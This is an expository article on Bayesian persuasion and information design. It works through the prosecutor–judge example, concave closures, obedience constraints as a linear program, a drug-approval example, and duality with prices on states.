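# Bayesian persuasion and information design between strategic agents

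## The basic model: one sender, one receiver and a signal chosen in advance

Bayesian persuasion is a part of economic theory that studies influence through information. One agent, the sender, wants another, the receiver, to make a particular choice. He cannot pay or threaten her. He can only decide in advance what she will learn before she chooses. The receiver starts with probabilities for the possible facts and revises them on new evidence by Bayes' rule, which gives the field its name. She is rational and knows both what the sender wants and how he arranged the information. The main result of the field is that the sender can often influence her choice anyway, sometimes substantially.

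The standard model and the name "Bayesian persuasion" come from Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*. Kamenica (2019), in his review *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, treats that name and "information design" as interchangeable, though he thinks people use the second more when the designer is a social planner or when several receivers interact. He contrasts the subject with mechanism design, where the designer chooses the rules of a game, such as an auction or a contract, and takes as given who knows what. An information designer instead chooses who knows what in a game whose rules are fixed. Economists have used the model to study bank stress tests, school grades, medical tests, police patrols and routing software for drivers.

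### The parts of the model and the order of moves

The *state* is a fact that the receiver does not know and that matters to her choice, such as whether a defendant is guilty or whether a product suits her. The sender and receiver start with the same probabilities for the possible states, called the *prior*. The receiver then takes an action a. Her payoff u(a, ω) and the sender's payoff v(a, ω) both depend on this action and the state ω. If the sender and receiver ranked the actions the same way in every state, the sender would let her learn everything, so the interesting cases are those where their rankings differ.

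A *signal* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each possible message. In symbols, π(s | ω) is the probability of message s when the state is ω. The *message* is the single outcome that the receiver observes, which in ordinary speech would be called the signal. With a medical test, the signal is the test together with its error rates, and "positive" is a message. Some papers call the signal an "information structure" or an "experiment".

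Kamenica sets out the order of moves in six steps:

1. The sender chooses a signal.
2. The receiver observes which signal he chose.
3. Chance draws the state, with the probabilities in the prior.
4. Chance draws a message, with the probabilities that the signal gives for that state.
5. The receiver sees the message.
6. The receiver acts.

The sender makes his only move at step 1, before anyone knows the state, and he cannot revise it. Theorists call this *commitment*; some real institutions come close to it and others do not. Everything after step 2 is mechanical. On seeing message s, the receiver computes her *posterior*, the revised probability of each state:

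μ(ω | s) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(s | ω′) μ₀(ω′)

Here μ₀ is the prior and the sum runs over all states ω′. The numerator is the probability that the state is ω and the message is s, and the denominator is the overall probability of message s. The receiver then takes the action with the highest expected payoff under the posterior. When two actions tie, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she picks the one the sender prefers.

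### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow introduce the model with a courtroom example. A judge (the receiver) must convict or acquit a defendant, who is guilty or innocent. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for the just verdict and 0 for the unjust one, so she convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is 0.5 or more. The prosecutor (the sender) gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses a signal by designing his investigation, which includes deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome.

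If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge's probability of guilt stays at 0.3 and she always acquits. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts exactly the guilty, who are 30 percent of defendants. His best choice is a partly informative investigation with two messages, "guilty" and "innocent". A guilty defendant always produces "guilty", while an innocent one produces "innocent" with probability 4/7 and "guilty" with probability 3/7.

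The judge uses Bayes' rule to respond to each message. The probability that the defendant is guilty and the investigation reports "guilty" is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the probability that the defendant is innocent and it reports "guilty" is 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3. The message "guilty" therefore appears 60 percent of the time, and the probability of guilt given that message is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict. The message "innocent" appears with probability 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4 and only for innocent defendants, so the probability of guilt drops to 0 and she acquits. So the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

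No signal can get the judge to convict more than 60 defendants in 100. She convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, and only 30 defendants in 100 are. If the prosecutor raises the rate of false "guilty" messages from 3/7 to 1/2, the posterior after "guilty" falls to 0.3/0.65, about 0.46, and the judge convicts no one. If he lowers the rate to 1/3, she still convicts on "guilty", but that message appears only 53 percent of the time.

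The assumption that the judge convicts when her posterior is exactly 0.5 matters very little. If she acquits when undecided, the prosecutor can set the false "guilty" rate at 0.42 instead of 3/7 (about 0.429). The posterior after a "guilty" signal is then about 0.505, and she convicts 59.4 percent of the time. He can get as close to 60 percent as he likes by moving the rate closer to 3/7.

The prosecutor can do this because Bayes' rule constrains the judge's beliefs only on average. Her posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, must average to the prior: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. This condition is called *Bayes plausibility*. The prosecutor therefore cannot raise her average belief in guilt, but he can make her convict more often, because her verdict flips at 0.5. Lowering her belief from 0.3 to 0 does him no harm, since she would acquit at 0.3 anyway, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.5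 changes the verdict. So he concentrates the evidence of innocence in cases he would have lost anyway. With a prior of 0.5 or more, he would gain nothing by investigating, because the judge would convict by default.

### Who gets the gain

The judge ends up no better off. Counting verdicts per 100 defendants:

| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Just verdicts |
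|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Complete | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

Under the prosecutor's best investigation, the judge is right 70 percent of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence. In every 100 cases, she makes 30 wrongful convictions instead of 30 wrongful acquittals. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025), a paper on receivers who must estimate the signal from data, contains the same comparison for any prior probability of guilt below one half. The judge's payoff is one minus that prior, both under the prosecutor's optimal signal and with no signal.

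This does not depend on the judge's threshold being one half. Suppose she considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. The prosecutor's best investigation then produces a false "guilty" for one innocent defendant in 21, and she convicts a third of all defendants. She now errs in about 3.3 cases per 100, down from 30. But by her own weights, 3.3 wrongful convictions are as bad as the 30 wrongful acquittals she would make with no investigation. The higher threshold forces the prosecutor to give her more accurate evidence, but that evidence still leaves her no better off on balance.

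The receiver does not lose, either. If she is rational, information cannot lower her expected payoff, because she can always ignore the message and act on her prior. Her beliefs are also accurate. After the message "guilty", she thinks the chance of guilt is one half, and exactly half of such defendants are guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion in the real world systematically harms receivers, limited rationality is probably part of the reason.

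The judge could obtain full disclosure if she could commit to acquitting unless the prosecutor runs the complete investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow note in a footnote that when both sides can commit and one action is worst for the sender, full disclosure is always an equilibrium, because the receiver can commit to that action whenever any doubt remains. In the basic model, the prosecutor's advantage comes from moving first, and the judge cannot commit to a response. Once she sees the message "guilty", acquitting is no better for her than convicting, so her threat to acquit is not credible.

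### What the model leaves out

Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out payments and anything else that would change the receiver's payoffs. The sender may choose an uninformative investigation, but he cannot misreport or suppress the result of the one he runs. The receiver knows the signal exactly, shares the sender's prior, applies Bayes' rule correctly and has no other source of evidence. The last assumption matters because a judge who puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5 would gain from even a small amount of extra information.

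The model applies even though no prosecutor can discover the whole truth. Kamenica redefines the state as the result of the most informative investigation available, so "complete information" means only everything the prosecutor could have found out. The model also covers investigations that proceed in stages, as real ones do, with the next test depending on the last result. A complete plan for such an investigation is itself one signal, since it fixes the probability of every final body of evidence in each state.

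### Garbling and Blackwell's order

Choosing a signal amounts to choosing how much noise to add to the best available evidence. The prosecutor could get his optimal investigation by running the complete one and then, whenever the result is "innocent", changing it to "guilty" with probability 3/7. Adding noise like this is called *garbling*. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) calls one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker can achieve with the first any expected losses that she can achieve with the second. Blackwell proved that an experiment is always more informative than its garblings and that, when there are only two states, any less informative experiment is a garbling of the more informative one. He extended the second result to more states two years later. The resulting order is only partial. For example, it does not rank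 the prosecutor's signal against one that never produces "guilty" for an innocent defendant but misses half of the guilty ones, because neither is a garbling of the other. A judge with a threshold of 0.5 does better with the second signal, which makes her right 85 percent of the time. A judge who convicts at any probability above 0.1 does better with the prosecutor's signal, because it sometimes proves innocence, whereas an "innocent" result from the other signal leaves the chance of guilt at about 0.18 and she convicts anyway.

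### Where the model came from

The mathematics is much older than the 2011 paper. Between 1966 and 1968 the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, partly with Richard Stearns, wrote a series of reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They worried that American negotiators, by acting on what they knew about their own arsenal, would reveal it to the Soviet side over a series of conferences. In their model, two players play the same game repeatedly, but only one of them knows which game it is. Each move by the informed player can reveal some of what he knows. Aumann and Maschler worked out how much he should reveal, and proved that he can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. They also developed the concave closure, a geometric tool that economists now use to find a sender's best signal. The reports circulated as hard-to-find typescripts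 until a book collected them in 1995.

Researchers disagree about how close this is to persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the two problems mathematically analogous, partly because Nash equilibria "implicitly allow for commitment". Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, quotes the remark with a "sic" and calls it disputable. Aumann and Maschler's informed player knows the state from the start and cannot bind himself to a rule, so in equilibrium he must have no reason to lie about what he knows. A sender who commits faces no such condition. Forges seems right. The formulas agree because Aumann and Maschler were computing the payoff that the informed player can guarantee himself, and there, as she notes, the honesty conditions hold automatically. In Aumann and Maschler's later work on games where the players' interests are not directly opposed, those conditions restrict what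 the informed player can do.

Economists reached the idea differently. Brocas and Carrillo's working paper *A Theory of Influence* (2005), which became *Influence through ignorance* (2007), studied a leader who controls a flow of public news, as a committee chair does when deciding when to end discussion and call a vote. The leader and the decision-maker see the same news at the same time, so the leader gains only from choosing when to stop. Brocas and Carrillo distinguished this from hiding information, because withholding what one knows is itself evidence, whereas someone who knows no more than his audience reveals nothing by deciding not to find out more. They also let the decision-maker gather news herself at a cost. The leader must then keep the news coming until she no longer finds it worthwhile to look further. His advantage falls in proportion to her cost and disappears when her own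 research is free.

Their leader has only one kind of evidence, a stream of equally reliable binary news items, and can choose only how much of it to release. *Optimal Information Disclosure* (Rayo and Segal, 2010) lets the sender design the disclosure rule itself, in a setting where he draws "prospects" that vary in their profit to him and their relevance to the receiver. He typically does best with partial disclosure, pooling profitable but less relevant prospects with relevant but less profitable ones so that the receiver accepts both. Kamenica and Gentzkow then allowed any finite set of states, very general payoffs and any signal. The concave closure works only with this free choice of signal. Kamenica thinks the explicit design step mattered as much as the mathematics, since Aumann and Maschler's technique had been used in the theory of repeated games for half a century without prompting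 any of the applications that followed 2011.

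## How the sender's best signal is found

It is hard to find the sender's best signal by comparing signals directly. A signal can use any number of messages, with any probabilities in each state, and adjusting these probabilities can change both how often a message appears and what the receiver does when she sees it. Kamenica and Gentzkow simplified the problem by letting the sender choose the receiver's posteriors first and then working out a signal that produces them.

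### Choosing posteriors instead of signals

Before the message arrives, nobody knows which posterior the receiver will end up with. The prosecutor's best investigation gives the judge a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4. Every signal produces a list like this, with some posteriors and a probability τ(μ) for each posterior μ. In symbols, Bayes plausibility is

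Σ τ(μ) μ(ω) = μ₀(ω) for every state ω

The sum runs over the posteriors in the list. Every signal satisfies the condition. Multiplying the probability of a message by the posterior probability of ω after that message gives the probability that the message and ω occur together. Adding these products over all messages gives the prior probability of ω.

The converse is the useful part. For any list of posteriors that averages to the prior, there is a signal that produces it. Give each posterior μₛ in the list its own message s, and set

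π(s | ω) = μₛ(ω) τ(μₛ) / μ₀(ω)

In each state these numbers add up to 1 across messages, because Bayes plausibility makes the numerators add up to μ₀(ω), so they define a valid signal. Message s appears with overall probability τ(μₛ), and Bayes' rule gives μₛ as the posterior. For the prosecutor, an innocent defendant produces the message "guilty" with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, as before.

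### The concave closure

Suppose the receiver holds the belief μ and takes her best action a*(μ). The sender's expected payoff is then

v̂(μ) = Σ μ(ω) v(a*(μ), ω)

with the sum over states. The belief enters twice, because it determines her action and also weights the states in which the sender collects his payoff. The second use is legitimate because the sender starts from the same prior and knows the same signal, so he agrees with her posterior. His payoff from a signal is the average of v̂ over the posteriors it induces.

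With two states, the problem can be drawn on a graph with the probability of one state on the horizontal axis and v̂ on the vertical axis. A signal that induces two posteriors, one on each side of the prior, corresponds to a straight line joining two points on the curve. The line's height at the prior is the sender's expected payoff from that signal, because the weights that average the posteriors to the prior also average the payoffs. The sender wants the line that is highest at the prior. The greatest height at each possible prior gives the *concave closure* V, the smallest concave function that lies on or above v̂.

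The best signal gives the sender an expected payoff of V(μ₀). No signal can do better, because V is concave and never below v̂. Since the posteriors average to the prior μ₀, the average of v̂ over them is at most V(μ₀). If the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour, some signal reaches V(μ₀), because each point on the graph of V is then an average of points on the graph of v̂. The sender gains from persuasion exactly when V(μ₀) is greater than v̂(μ₀).

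In the courtroom example, v̂ is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher. Its concave closure rises linearly from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5 and is flat after that, so its value at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

Even if the best signal reveals little, the sender is never tempted to investigate further after an unwelcome message, so he does not need to commit to stopping. If V were above v̂ at one of the posteriors, he could have replaced that posterior with a better mixture from the start, so the signal would not have been the best one.

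With three states the graph becomes a surface over a triangle, and with more it cannot be drawn. The result still holds for any finite number of states, but finding the signal requires another method.

### Recommended actions and the linear program

Suppose three outcomes of an investigation all lead the judge to convict. The prosecutor could replace them with a single message, "convict". The judge would still convict, because if convicting is at least as good as acquitting after each outcome, it is also at least as good when she knows only that one of the three occurred. The probability of conviction in each state stays the same, and so do both players' payoffs. Doing this for every action turns any signal into one whose messages are recommendations that the receiver follows. The sender therefore never needs more messages than actions, and Kamenica notes that he never needs more messages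 than states either.

A recommendation works only if the receiver wants to follow it, knowing how the sender generates it. Let π(a | ω) be the probability of recommending action a in state ω. The *obedience* condition is

Σ μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0 for every recommended action a and every alternative b

After the recommendation a, the receiver's posterior probability of state ω is proportional to μ₀(ω) π(a | ω). The left side is therefore her expected gain from taking a instead of b, multiplied by the probability of the recommendation, so it has the same sign as that gain.

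The unknowns π(a | ω) enter this condition only in a linear way, and the same goes for the sender's payoff. His problem is therefore a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves routinely:

- maximise Σ μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) v(a, ω), summed over all states and actions
- subject to obedience for every pair of actions
- with probabilities π(a | ω) that are never negative and add up to 1 in each state

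Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, write the sender's problem as a linear program. With n actions and m states, the program has nm unknowns and n(n − 1) obedience conditions, so it is small unless the number of states is very large.

In one example, a financial adviser recommends one of two stocks to a client. Each stock is independently of low, moderate or high type, with equal chances. The client cares about short-term returns, which are 0 for a low stock, 1 + ε for a moderate one and 2 for a high one, where ε is small and positive. The adviser cares about long-term returns, which are 1 for a moderate stock and 0 for the others. If he tells her everything, she buys a high stock whenever there is one, and his expected payoff is 1/3, the same as if he tells her nothing. His best signal recommends the moderate stock when exactly one is moderate and otherwise picks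 a stock at random. She follows the recommendation because the recommended stock has a slightly higher expected short-term return, 1 + 5ε/9 compared with 1 + ε/9 for the other. She therefore buys a moderate stock whenever one exists, which raises his expected payoff to 5/9.

Recommending actions is enough to achieve the sender's best outcome only if the receiver optimises exactly. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) considers a receiver who may take any action that is close enough to the best. The sender must then consider the whole set of actions that are good enough after each message, and naming one action may not determine that set. Even with two actions and three states, the best signal made of recommendations can give the sender only half of what he could get from a richer one.

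### When persuasion pays

If v̂ is concave, every line joining two points on its curve lies on or below the curve, so spreading out the receiver's beliefs cannot help the sender, who may as well stay silent. If v̂ is strictly convex, every such line lies above the curve between its endpoints, so the sender gains by spreading beliefs further until the receiver is certain of the state, which is full disclosure.

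Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate both cases with a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. The politician chooses a policy between 0 and 1 and wants it to equal the socially best policy ω, so she sets it at her expected value of ω. The lobbyist's ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed position greater than 1 and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about what is socially best. Apart from terms that no signal can change, his expected payoff is (2α − 1) times the square of her expected value of ω. This is convex if α is above one half, so he funds a fully revealing study, and concave if α is below one half, so he funds none. He wants the policy to move by α for each unit change in ω. It moves by one unit under full disclosure and stays fixed without a study, so he chooses whichever response is closer to α.

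Industry-funded studies often look slanted, which doesn't fit this result. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that the lobbyists may be able to distort the results afterwards, or that the payoffs may differ from those in the example. We can't tell from the example alone which explanation applies.

With a finite number of actions, v̂ is usually neither concave nor convex, because it jumps wherever the receiver switches actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow found a test for this case that needs no graph. There is *information the sender would share* if, for some belief μₕ, a sender who privately held that belief would rather have the receiver act on it than take her default action, the one she takes at the prior. If no such belief exists, the sender can't gain from persuasion, because after any message he would have been at least as happy with the default.

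Suppose that at some belief μₕ the receiver takes an action that gives the sender a higher expected payoff than her default action would. If she strictly prefers the default at the prior, the sender always gains from persuasion. Some belief μₗ lies on the opposite side of the prior from μₕ, close enough to the prior that she still takes the default there. Because the prior lies between μₗ and μₕ, some signal induces exactly these two beliefs. At μₗ she acts as she would without a signal, and at μₕ the sender does better than under the default. This works even when his payoff depends on the state, because his expected payoff from a fixed action is linear in the belief, so its average across the two beliefs equals its value at the prior.

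The requirement of a strict preference is mild. With finitely many actions, the priors at which the receiver is indifferent form a set of measure zero, such as the single point 0.5 in the courtroom example. The sender therefore benefits from persuasion *generically*, meaning at all but these priors, whenever there is information the sender would share. The gain may be tiny, though, and it can shrink towards zero as the number of actions grows.

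### What optimal signals have in common

The judge acquits only when she is certain the defendant is innocent, and when she convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Both features hold well beyond this example.

Suppose one action is worse for the sender than any other in every state. If the best signal leads the receiver to take that action, she is certain that it is right for her. Otherwise, she would give some weight to a state in which she would choose differently if she knew it had occurred. The sender could do better by revealing that state whenever it occurred, because she would then choose an action he prefers. In the remaining cases, her action could be no worse for him than the one she was already taking.

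The other feature is that, if the sender gains from persuasion, the receiver is indifferent between two actions at any *interior* belief the best signal induces. An interior belief is one that rules out no state. If the judge strictly preferred to convict after the message "guilty", the prosecutor could send that message about a few more innocent defendants and she would still convict. A general proof must rule out a knife-edge case in which the sender is indifferent between two actions, but a slight change to his payoffs removes that case. A car salesman who follows the theory will tell some customers frankly that the car is not for them, which makes the others just willing to buy.

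The judge's certainty after the message "innocent" is more fragile than her indifference when she convicts, because it depends on evidence being free. *Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013) shows this by charging the prosecutor for his investigation. Costs normally rule out the graphical method, because the prosecutor's payoff then depends on the signal as well as the posterior. The method still works if the cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy, which is highest when guilt and innocence are equally likely and zero when the judge is certain. When the cost is twice the expected reduction in entropy, the prosecutor's best investigation leaves a 15 percent chance of guilt after the message "innocent", and 28 percent of guilty defendants now go free. The judge convicts 43 percent of defendants, down from 60 percent when evidence is free,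 and is still exactly indifferent when she convicts. When the cost is ten times the reduction, the prosecutor does not investigate.

When evidence is free, the sender need only consider beliefs at the corners of the regions in which the receiver takes each action. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2025) uses this result, which is due to Lipnowski and Mathevet. Within a region the receiver's action is fixed, so the sender's payoff is linear in the belief, and he loses nothing by splitting an interior belief into beliefs at the corners. With two states, the corners are the beliefs at which the receiver switches action and the two beliefs that put all probability on one state.

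Mensch uses this to test for a hidden sender. In his example, a decision-maker has four actions and a prior of 0.5, and her choices reveal that she acts on posteriors of 0.4 and 0.8. The same action is optimal for her at every posterior from 0.2 to 0.6, so a signal could replace 0.4 with 0.2 a third of the time and 0.5 the rest without changing what she does in either state. The sender's payoff would be the same, but part of it would now come from leaving her at the prior. If he gains from persuasion at all, he could do better by persuading her there too, so the original signal was not his best. The argument doesn't depend on his preferences, so an analyst who knows only the decision-maker's payoffs can rule out an optimal persuader from her choices.

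### A worked problem with three actions

Suppose a firm wants approval for a drug that is either safe or unsafe. A regulator can reject it, approve it for restricted use or approve it fully. The firm's payoff depends only on the regulator's decision.

| Decision | Regulator's payoff if safe | Regulator's payoff if unsafe | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted approval | 1 | −1 | 0.7 |
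| Full approval | 2 | −5 | 1 |

If μ is the probability that the drug is safe, restricted approval gives the regulator 2μ − 1 and full approval gives her 7μ − 5. She therefore rejects the drug when μ is below 0.5, grants restricted approval from 0.5 to 0.8, and grants full approval from 0.8 up. The firm's payoff is a step function that jumps at those two thresholds. Its concave closure joins the points (0, 0), (0.5, 0.7), (0.8, 1) and (1, 1) with straight lines.

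If the prior is 0.6 and the regulator gets no further information, she grants restricted approval and the firm gets 0.7. The concave closure at 0.6 is 0.8, which lies on the line joining the firm's payoffs at posteriors 0.5 and 0.8. The best signal therefore induces a posterior of 0.5 with probability 2/3 and a posterior of 0.8 with probability 1/3. The recovery formula gives the firm's best trial. A safe drug gets the message "full" with probability 0.8 × (1/3) / 0.6 = 4/9, and an unsafe one with probability 0.2 × (1/3) / 0.4 = 1/6. Otherwise the message is "restricted". Both obedience conditions that matter hold with equality, since the regulator is indifferent between rejection and restricted approval at 0.5 and between restricted and full approval at 0.8. Her expected payoff is 0.2, the same as without the trial.

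Suppose that restricted approval is worth only 0.5 to the firm. The point (0.5, 0.5) falls below the straight line from (0, 0) to (0.8, 1), which has a height of 0.625 there, so restricted approval is no longer on the closure. At a prior of 0.6, the firm now gives up a guaranteed restricted approval for a trial that ends in full approval three times in four and in rejection otherwise. The regulator's expected payoff rises to 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. In the courtroom, the judge could gain nothing because the prosecutor wanted only a conviction and gave her just enough evidence to make her willing to convict. The regulator gains because the firm needs stronger evidence to get full approval. At a posterior of 0.8, she is indifferent between the two kinds of approval but strictly prefers both to rejection.

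The third action also creates waste. The trial run by the firm that values restricted approval at 0.7 sometimes leads to full approval for unsafe drugs and only restricted approval for safe ones. Swapping these decisions between safe and unsafe drugs, with the total number of full approvals held constant, would leave the firm exactly as well off. If every full approval went to a safe drug, the regulator's payoff would rise from 0.2 to about 0.53. But no signal can achieve this, because only 40 percent of the drugs in the restricted group would then be safe, and the regulator would reject them all.

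In *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025) prove that this kind of waste is common. They call an outcome efficient if no other way of assigning actions to states, including those the receiver would not go along with, would make one side better off without hurting the other. For almost all payoffs, an outcome can be efficient only if the number of actions that occur in each state, added up across states, is less than the number of players plus the number of states. In the drug problem that limit is four. The trial uses two actions in each state, for a total of four, so it fails the test. The prosecutor's investigation has a total of three, so it passes. An outcome can pass and still be inefficient, as one of their examples shows. They credit Ichihashi with the proof that persuasion is always efficient when the receiver has two actions.

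### Closer preferences can mean less information

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender may reveal less to a receiver whose preferences are more aligned with his own. They call her preferences more aligned with his after a change if, at every belief, he likes her new choice at least as much as her old one. Greater alignment never lowers the sender's payoff. It makes the receiver more responsive in ways he likes, which encourages him to inform her, but it also lets him persuade her with weaker evidence.

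The courtroom example isolates the second effect if the prior probability of guilt stays at 0.3 and only the judge's dislike of wrongful convictions varies. If she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9, the prosecutor can send a false "guilty" message for at most one innocent defendant in 21. If her threshold is 0.5, he can do so for nine in 21. If it is 0.25, she convicts everyone by default and he investigates nothing. As the judge's preferences move closer to the prosecutor's, she receives a noisier version of the evidence a stricter judge would get.

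Changing the prosecutor instead has the opposite effect. Suppose he adds ρ times the judge's payoff to his own. Convicting an innocent defendant is then worth 1 to him and acquitting one is worth ρ. If ρ is below 1, he runs the same investigation as before. If it is above 1, he no longer wants to convict the innocent and runs the complete investigation. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (Curello and Sinander, 2022) explains why a sender who comes to care about the receiver tends to move in this direction. Because information never hurts the receiver, her payoff under her best action is a convex function of her belief. Adding a positive multiple of it makes the sender's v̂ more convex, and convexity makes him want to spread her beliefs.

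With two states, Curello and Sinander prove that such a sender never chooses a less informative signal. With more states, in problems where payoffs depend only on the average of the state, they prove only that his new signal is not strictly less informative than the old one. The new signal may reveal more about some states and less about others, unless his payoff curve has a particular shape. Even this weaker result can fail if he cares about the receiver in a way that puts extra weight on her worst outcomes, because a concave function of her payoff need not be convex in her belief.

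Some disagreements don't affect the sender's best signal. In the lobbying example, the lobbyist's choice between full disclosure and silence depends only on α, even if the fixed position ω* is far above anything the politician would choose. The distance lowers his expected payoff by the same amount whatever she learns. This relies on the lobbyist being the one who commits. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that when the politician instead commits in advance to how she will respond to his messages, how much he tells her also depends on ω*.

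## Problems with many states: averages, linear programming and computing time

The sender can't draw the concave closure when there are more than three states. With ten, for example, a belief is a point in nine dimensions. Kamenica notes that economists can still use the closure to learn some general features of the best signal, but not to find the signal itself. If the state can be any number in an interval, such as the quality of a product, each belief is a distribution over that interval, and the set of beliefs has infinitely many dimensions. Economists have therefore looked for problems with more structure, and for ways to prove that a proposed signal is best without drawing the closure.

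### When only the average matters

In many problems the receiver cares only about the expected value of the state, as when a buyer purchases a product if its expected quality is high enough. If the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, then it depends on her posterior only through the mean, so he can plot his payoff against that one number however many states there are.

Suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver acts if her posterior mean is at least 0.7. The sender gets 1 if she acts and 0 otherwise. If he says nothing, her mean stays at 0.5 and she never acts. If he reveals the state, she acts with probability 0.3. His best signal reveals only whether the state is above 0.4. The states above 0.4 average exactly 0.7, so she acts with probability 0.6. He can't do better, because the states in which she acts must average at least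 0.7. Among sets of states with probability q, the top of the interval has the highest average, 1 − q/2, which is below 0.7 once q exceeds 0.6.

Like the judge in the courtroom example, the receiver gains nothing from the sender's signal. If acting is worth ω − 0.7 to her in state ω, her expected payoff is zero with or without the signal. Full disclosure would give her 0.045.

In such problems, the concave closure of the plot over means is only an upper bound on the sender's payoff. Every list of posteriors that averages to the prior comes from some signal, but a list of means that averages to the prior mean may not. In this example, the closure rises in a straight line from 0 at a mean of 0 to 1 at a mean of 0.7, so its height at the prior mean of 0.5 is 5/7, or about 0.71. To achieve this payoff, a signal would have to give the receiver a mean of 0 with probability 2/7 and a mean of 0.7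 with probability 5/7. No signal can do this, because a mean of exactly 0 requires her to be certain that the state is 0, and the state is almost never exactly 0. The closure is still of some use, because if it lies above the sender's payoff at the prior mean, he knows that some signal is better for him than sending no signal.

In *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) show which distributions of posterior means a signal can produce. For a given signal, let G(t) be the probability that the receiver's posterior mean is at most t, and let C(x) be the area under G from 0 to x. C is lowest when the signal reveals nothing and highest when it reveals everything. A distribution of means is feasible exactly when its C is convex and lies between these two bounds. Equivalently, the prior must be a *mean-preserving spread* of the distribution of means,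 because pooling states can only pull the means closer together.

With the uniform prior, full disclosure gives C(x) = x²/2, and no disclosure gives C(x) = 0 up to 0.5 and x − 0.5 after that. The slope of C just to the left of 0.7 is the probability that the receiver doesn't act, so the sender wants it as small as possible. C must be at least 0.2 at 0.7. The flattest line that reaches this height there without crossing above x²/2 touches that curve at 0.4, where its slope is 0.4. The probability that the receiver doesn't act is therefore at least 0.4, and the sender's cutoff is the point of contact, 0.4. This method works well when the receiver has few actions, because the sender's payoff is then a step function with few steps.

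### Prices on states

For more complicated payoffs it helps to have a test that proves a signal is best without comparing it to every other signal. Linear programming supplies one. Every linear program has a companion problem, the *dual*, whose solutions set limits on what the original can achieve. In persuasion, the dual assigns a price p(ω) to each state. The prices must be high enough that, at every belief μ, the expected price is at least the sender's payoff v̂(μ). For any signal, this gives

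Σ τ(μ) v̂(μ) ≤ Σ τ(μ) Σ μ(ω) p(ω) = Σ μ₀(ω) p(ω)

The equality is Bayes plausibility, so the average price under the prior is an upper limit on the sender's payoff from any signal. The dual problem is to find the prices that minimize this limit. If a signal reaches the limit, it is optimal, and anyone can verify this by checking the prices.

For the prosecutor, let the price of guilt be 2 and the price of innocence 0, so the expected price at a belief μ is 2μ. His payoff is 0 at beliefs below 0.5 and 1 at beliefs of 0.5 or more, so the expected price is never below his payoff. His expected payoff therefore cannot exceed the average price under the prior, which is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. His investigation gets a conviction 60 percent of the time, so it is optimal.

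Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, interpret such prices through an imaginary market in which the sender is a consumer who buys posteriors, with the prior as his endowment. At the prosecutor's prices, a posterior of 0.5 costs 1 and gives him one conviction, while a posterior of 0 costs nothing and gives him none. A posterior of 1 costs 2 but still gives him only one conviction, so he never proves guilt conclusively. The prices are also marginal values. One more guilty defendant is worth two convictions to him, because the judge will convict that defendant and one more innocent one. Another innocent defendant is worth nothing, since he already has more of them than he can get convicted.

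Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024) develop the general theory in *The Persuasion Duality*. They show that the optimal prices give the slope of the concave closure at the prior, and that a signal and a set of admissible prices are both optimal if and only if the sender's payoff equals the expected price at every posterior the signal induces.

When only the mean matters, the sender can look for a convex price function that is never below his payoff. Because the function is convex, the average price of any pool of states is at least the price at the pool's mean, which is at least his payoff there. In the threshold example, let the price be 0 up to 0.4 and (ω − 0.4)/0.3 above it. This function is convex, equals 1 at 0.7 and is never below the sender's payoff. Its average over the interval is 0.36/0.6 = 0.6, which is what his signal earns.

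The prices also show how much freedom the sender has in choosing an optimal signal. Every state below 0.4 has a price of zero, so he loses nothing by revealing those states exactly. Revealing them and pooling the higher states is called *upper censorship*. Above 0.4 the price rises in a straight line, so he can also split the high states into several pools, provided each averages 0.7. But no optimal signal mixes states from both sides of 0.4, because the price function bends there and the average price of the states in a mixed pool would exceed the sender's payoff from it.

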